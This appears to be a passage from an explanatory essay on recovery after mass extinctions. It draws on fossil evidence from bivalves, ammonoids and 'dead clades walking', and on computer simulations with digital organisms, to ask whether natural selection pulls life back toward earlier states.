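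Chance in this sense can't explain why extinction rates rise and fall with the number of genera, but that doesn't show that natural selection is responsible. Suppose the seas have room for 1,000 species, all equally good at surviving and multiplying. When there is plenty of room, their number grows at 20% per million years, and growth slows to zero as the seas fill. The number of species returns to 90% of the limit in about 11 million years if an extinction kills half the species, 18 million if it kills 80%, and 26 million if it kills 95%.

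This imaginary sea has a target, a broad basin and robustness to huge disturbances. It rebounds quickly, often and in much the same way each time. Yet no species is better adapted than any other, and it makes no difference which ones die. Any growing population of species that refills empty space would behave this way, like the identical bacteria in fresh broth. A return in numbers is therefore weak evidence that natural selection is optimizing anything.

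A trend that resumes after an extinction is more informative, because refilling alone would not give it a direction. In the Late Cretaceous, many lineages of snails and five of the 14 orders of sea urchins independently evolved larvae that do not feed on plankton. The end-Cretaceous extinction killed species with and without such larvae at about the same rate. Afterwards, according to Jablonski, more lineages of snails and at least three further orders of sea urchins did the same. A similar selection pressure had apparently returned. But if feeding larvae are easier to lose than to regain, a bias in the available variation could have helped produce the same trend.

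*Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences* describes a continuing debate among palaeontologists over whether mass extinctions are fundamental transitions or interruptions of longer trends. The larvae fit the second view, but other features of life changed permanently.

### Roles that survived and roles that came back

Bivalves provide a detailed test of whether ecological roles return. Edie, Collins and Jablonski (2025), in *The end-Cretaceous mass extinction restructured functional diversity*, sorted 438 genera into 37 roles by how they fed, where they lived, how they moved and whether they attached themselves to something. The extinction removed 61% of the genera but at most two of the roles.

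Many roles would survive even if genera died at random. A role filled by one genus would disappear 61% of the time, but one filled by five genera only about 8% of the time. Edie and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random extinctions of the same size. At least three roles disappeared in 96% of them, so roles survived the real extinction somewhat better than expected by chance.

This is resistance rather than recovery. If a shove doesn't move the ball, we learn that it is hard to move, but not whether the valley would bring it back. The number of genera in each role is better evidence of whether there was recovery, because the extinction did change it, leaving the surviving genera spread more evenly among the roles. If the old distribution had been an attractor, the roles that were rich in genera before the extinction should have become rich again in roughly the same order.

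They did so only in part. Most of the richest roles before the extinction are still among the richest, and most of the poorest are still poor, but the ranking has otherwise changed considerably. The number of survivors in each role did not determine its number of genera today either. Edie and colleagues simulated every role growing in proportion to its share of the 172 surviving genera, so that a role with ten survivors, for example, would have about 78 of today's 1,349 genera. Of the 47 roles that exist today, 10 have more genera than this model predicts, 23 have fewer and only 14 fit. The 12 roles that appeared after the extinction have at most six genera each, although most of these roles are more than 28 million years old.

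The mismatch does not rule out an attractor, because the target may have moved. The tropics have narrowed since the Cretaceous, and new predators have evolved. But nobody could have used the old distribution to predict today's in detail.

Some roles disappeared and then returned, which makes them better candidates for a basin than the roles that never disappeared. The end-Cretaceous extinction wiped out whole groups of fast-swimming fish, and other fish soon took up the same way of life. As many as 17 roles disappeared on land at the end of the Triassic, and new or surviving lineages later filled most of them. In Patagonia, Aberhan and Kiessling found that two new bivalve species replaced two lost ones with the same role and became dominant offshore.

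Lineages seldom regained a role they had lost. Edie and colleagues counted 16 cases in which a bivalve family survived the extinction but lost one of its roles. Only two families regained theirs, including the scallops, which regained the ability to swim. Other families may have taken the vacant roles first, or the survivors may have lost the traits they needed.

The rudists, an extinct group of bivalves, may have got some of their food from algae in their tissues. If so, two of their roles have never returned, even though warm, shallow seas have. Their closest living relatives had been evolving separately for at least 200 million years and had very different bodies. Giant clams evolved a similar but not identical way of life. Edie and colleagues call living with algae a "fatal attractor" for bivalves, because bivalves evolved it in each of the three great eras of animal life, and the lineages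 that had it in the first two died out in mass extinctions. Ordinary selection can thus repeatedly draw lineages toward a state in which they are unlikely to survive the next large disturbance.

How long a role stays empty depends partly on which lineages are available to fill it. Mammals already existed when the large dinosaurs died out, and they later became the large plant-eaters and predators on land. Reefs took much longer to return after the Devonian extinctions. The National Academies' *Effects of Past Global Change on Life* (1995) reports that no community of organisms built large reef frameworks during the Mississippian and Pennsylvanian, which together lasted about 60 million years, and gives this as an example of a shortage of lineages able to respond.

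The rise of mammals counts as a recovery if the target is having large plant-eaters and predators on land, but not if it is having large dinosaurs, which did not return.

### Variety of form and failed recoveries

The number of species can recover after an extinction while other kinds of diversity do not. In *Changes in metazoan functional diversity across the Cambrian Radiation*, Murphy, Penny and colleagues (2025) studied animals with skeletons in Siberia before and after an extinction about 513.5 million years ago. The number of groups soon rose again, but the range of ecological roles kept shrinking for about five million years.

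Extinctions can reduce the variety of forms less than the number of species, because random losses tend to thin out the range of shapes without removing whole parts of it. Ammonoids, shelled relatives of squid, sometimes evolved back into parts of the range that extinctions had removed. According to Jablonski, some Triassic extinctions left survivors near the centre of the range of shell shapes and others left them around its edges, and in both cases new species filled in the rest. The ammonoids thus reached a similar range from different starting points, as they would in a basin of attraction, or if their shapes varied at random within fixed limits for long enough.

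A severe extinction can also cause a founder effect, like the one in the lizards descended from single pairs. *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out that a few surviving species rarely represent all the forms that existed before. Their descendants may therefore differ from the earlier fauna even if selection did not favour the change.

Some groups survive a large loss of diversity but never recover from it. In 2002 Jablonski named them "dead clades walking", a clade being a lineage with all its descendants. Barnes, Sclafani and Zaffos (2021), in *Dead clades walking are a pervasive macroevolutionary pattern*, examined 134 orders of marine invertebrates and found that 70 had a large drop in their number of genera and never recovered. Of these drops, 38 came at mass extinctions and 32 at other times. These 70 orders typically lasted another 30 million years, and seven are still alive.

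Part of this pattern follows from the method, because Barnes and colleagues looked for the last large drop before each order disappeared, and any order that declines in steps must have such a drop. The long survival of many orders is more surprising. They persisted for tens of millions of years but did not return to their former diversity, so survival and recovery are separate kinds of robustness.

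Groups that recovered from one decline did not always recover from later ones. Nautiluses recovered from the end-Permian extinction but not from the end-Triassic one. Rhynchonellids, an order of brachiopods (shelled animals), recovered from three mass extinctions but not from a drop in the Late Jurassic, when there was no mass extinction. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the particular conditions of each event mattered more than some inborn weakness. In terms of basins, a disturbance that a group could absorb under one set of rules may be too large under another.

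In Jablonski's study of 182 orders that lived in the Paleozoic, the era that ended with the Permian, how long an order persisted after an extinction was unrelated to how many of its genera had survived. Some orders recovered from a few genera, while others declined despite having many. If each group has a basin and fails once it crosses the edge, the number of surviving genera alone does not show where that edge is.

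### Extinctions in a computer

The history of life happened only once, but researchers can repeat a simulated extinction and compare it with runs that have no extinction. They can also disturb the simulation's state without permanently changing its rules.

In *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012) used digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In some runs, the team killed programs at random in a single moment, which ecologists call a pulse. In others, it imposed a press, a long period of scarce resources in which some programs were more likely to survive. Strong extinctions of both kinds left long-lasting marks on the programs' family trees, including on the age of the most recent ancestor shared by all living programs.

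A small example shows why this age can change. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 programs belong to a branch that split from all the others long ago. If a random extinction kills 99% of the programs, the whole branch has about a 90% chance of disappearing. If it does, the remaining programs share a more recent ancestor. Their number can soon return to 1,000, but later evolution cannot restore the lost branch.

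Other features of a family tree do recover. *The tree balance signature of mass extinction is erased by continued evolution* simulated trees of species in which an inherited trait determined how quickly each species split. The simulated extinctions killed 50%, 75% or 90% of the species, either at random or starting with those that split fastest or slowest. The trees then regrew under the same rules.

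The number of species either returned to its old level or settled at a new one. The extinctions also changed the trees' balance, which measures how evenly species are divided between the two sides of each split. For example, eight species split four and four are more balanced than eight split seven and one. The change in balance disappeared as the trees continued to evolve, so balance behaved as though it had an attractor, whereas the ancestry of the digital organisms retained traces of the extinction.

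Neither result isolates the effect of natural selection. The model of family trees had no environment to which species could become better adapted, and digital organisms can refill an empty computer whether or not they adapt. To separate selection from population regrowth, researchers could repeat an extinction in a digital world where every program copies itself equally fast. The number of programs should recover there too. If a complex ability returned reliably only in the world with selection, that would be much better evidence that selection had restored it.

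The artificial environment also makes recovery easier, because the rules in the tree model never changed and the scarcity in the digital world eventually ended. Recovery under these conditions is more like that of the fruit flies that researchers returned to their ancestral environment than that of the bivalves of the past 66 million years, whose climate, predators and competitors kept changing while they recovered.
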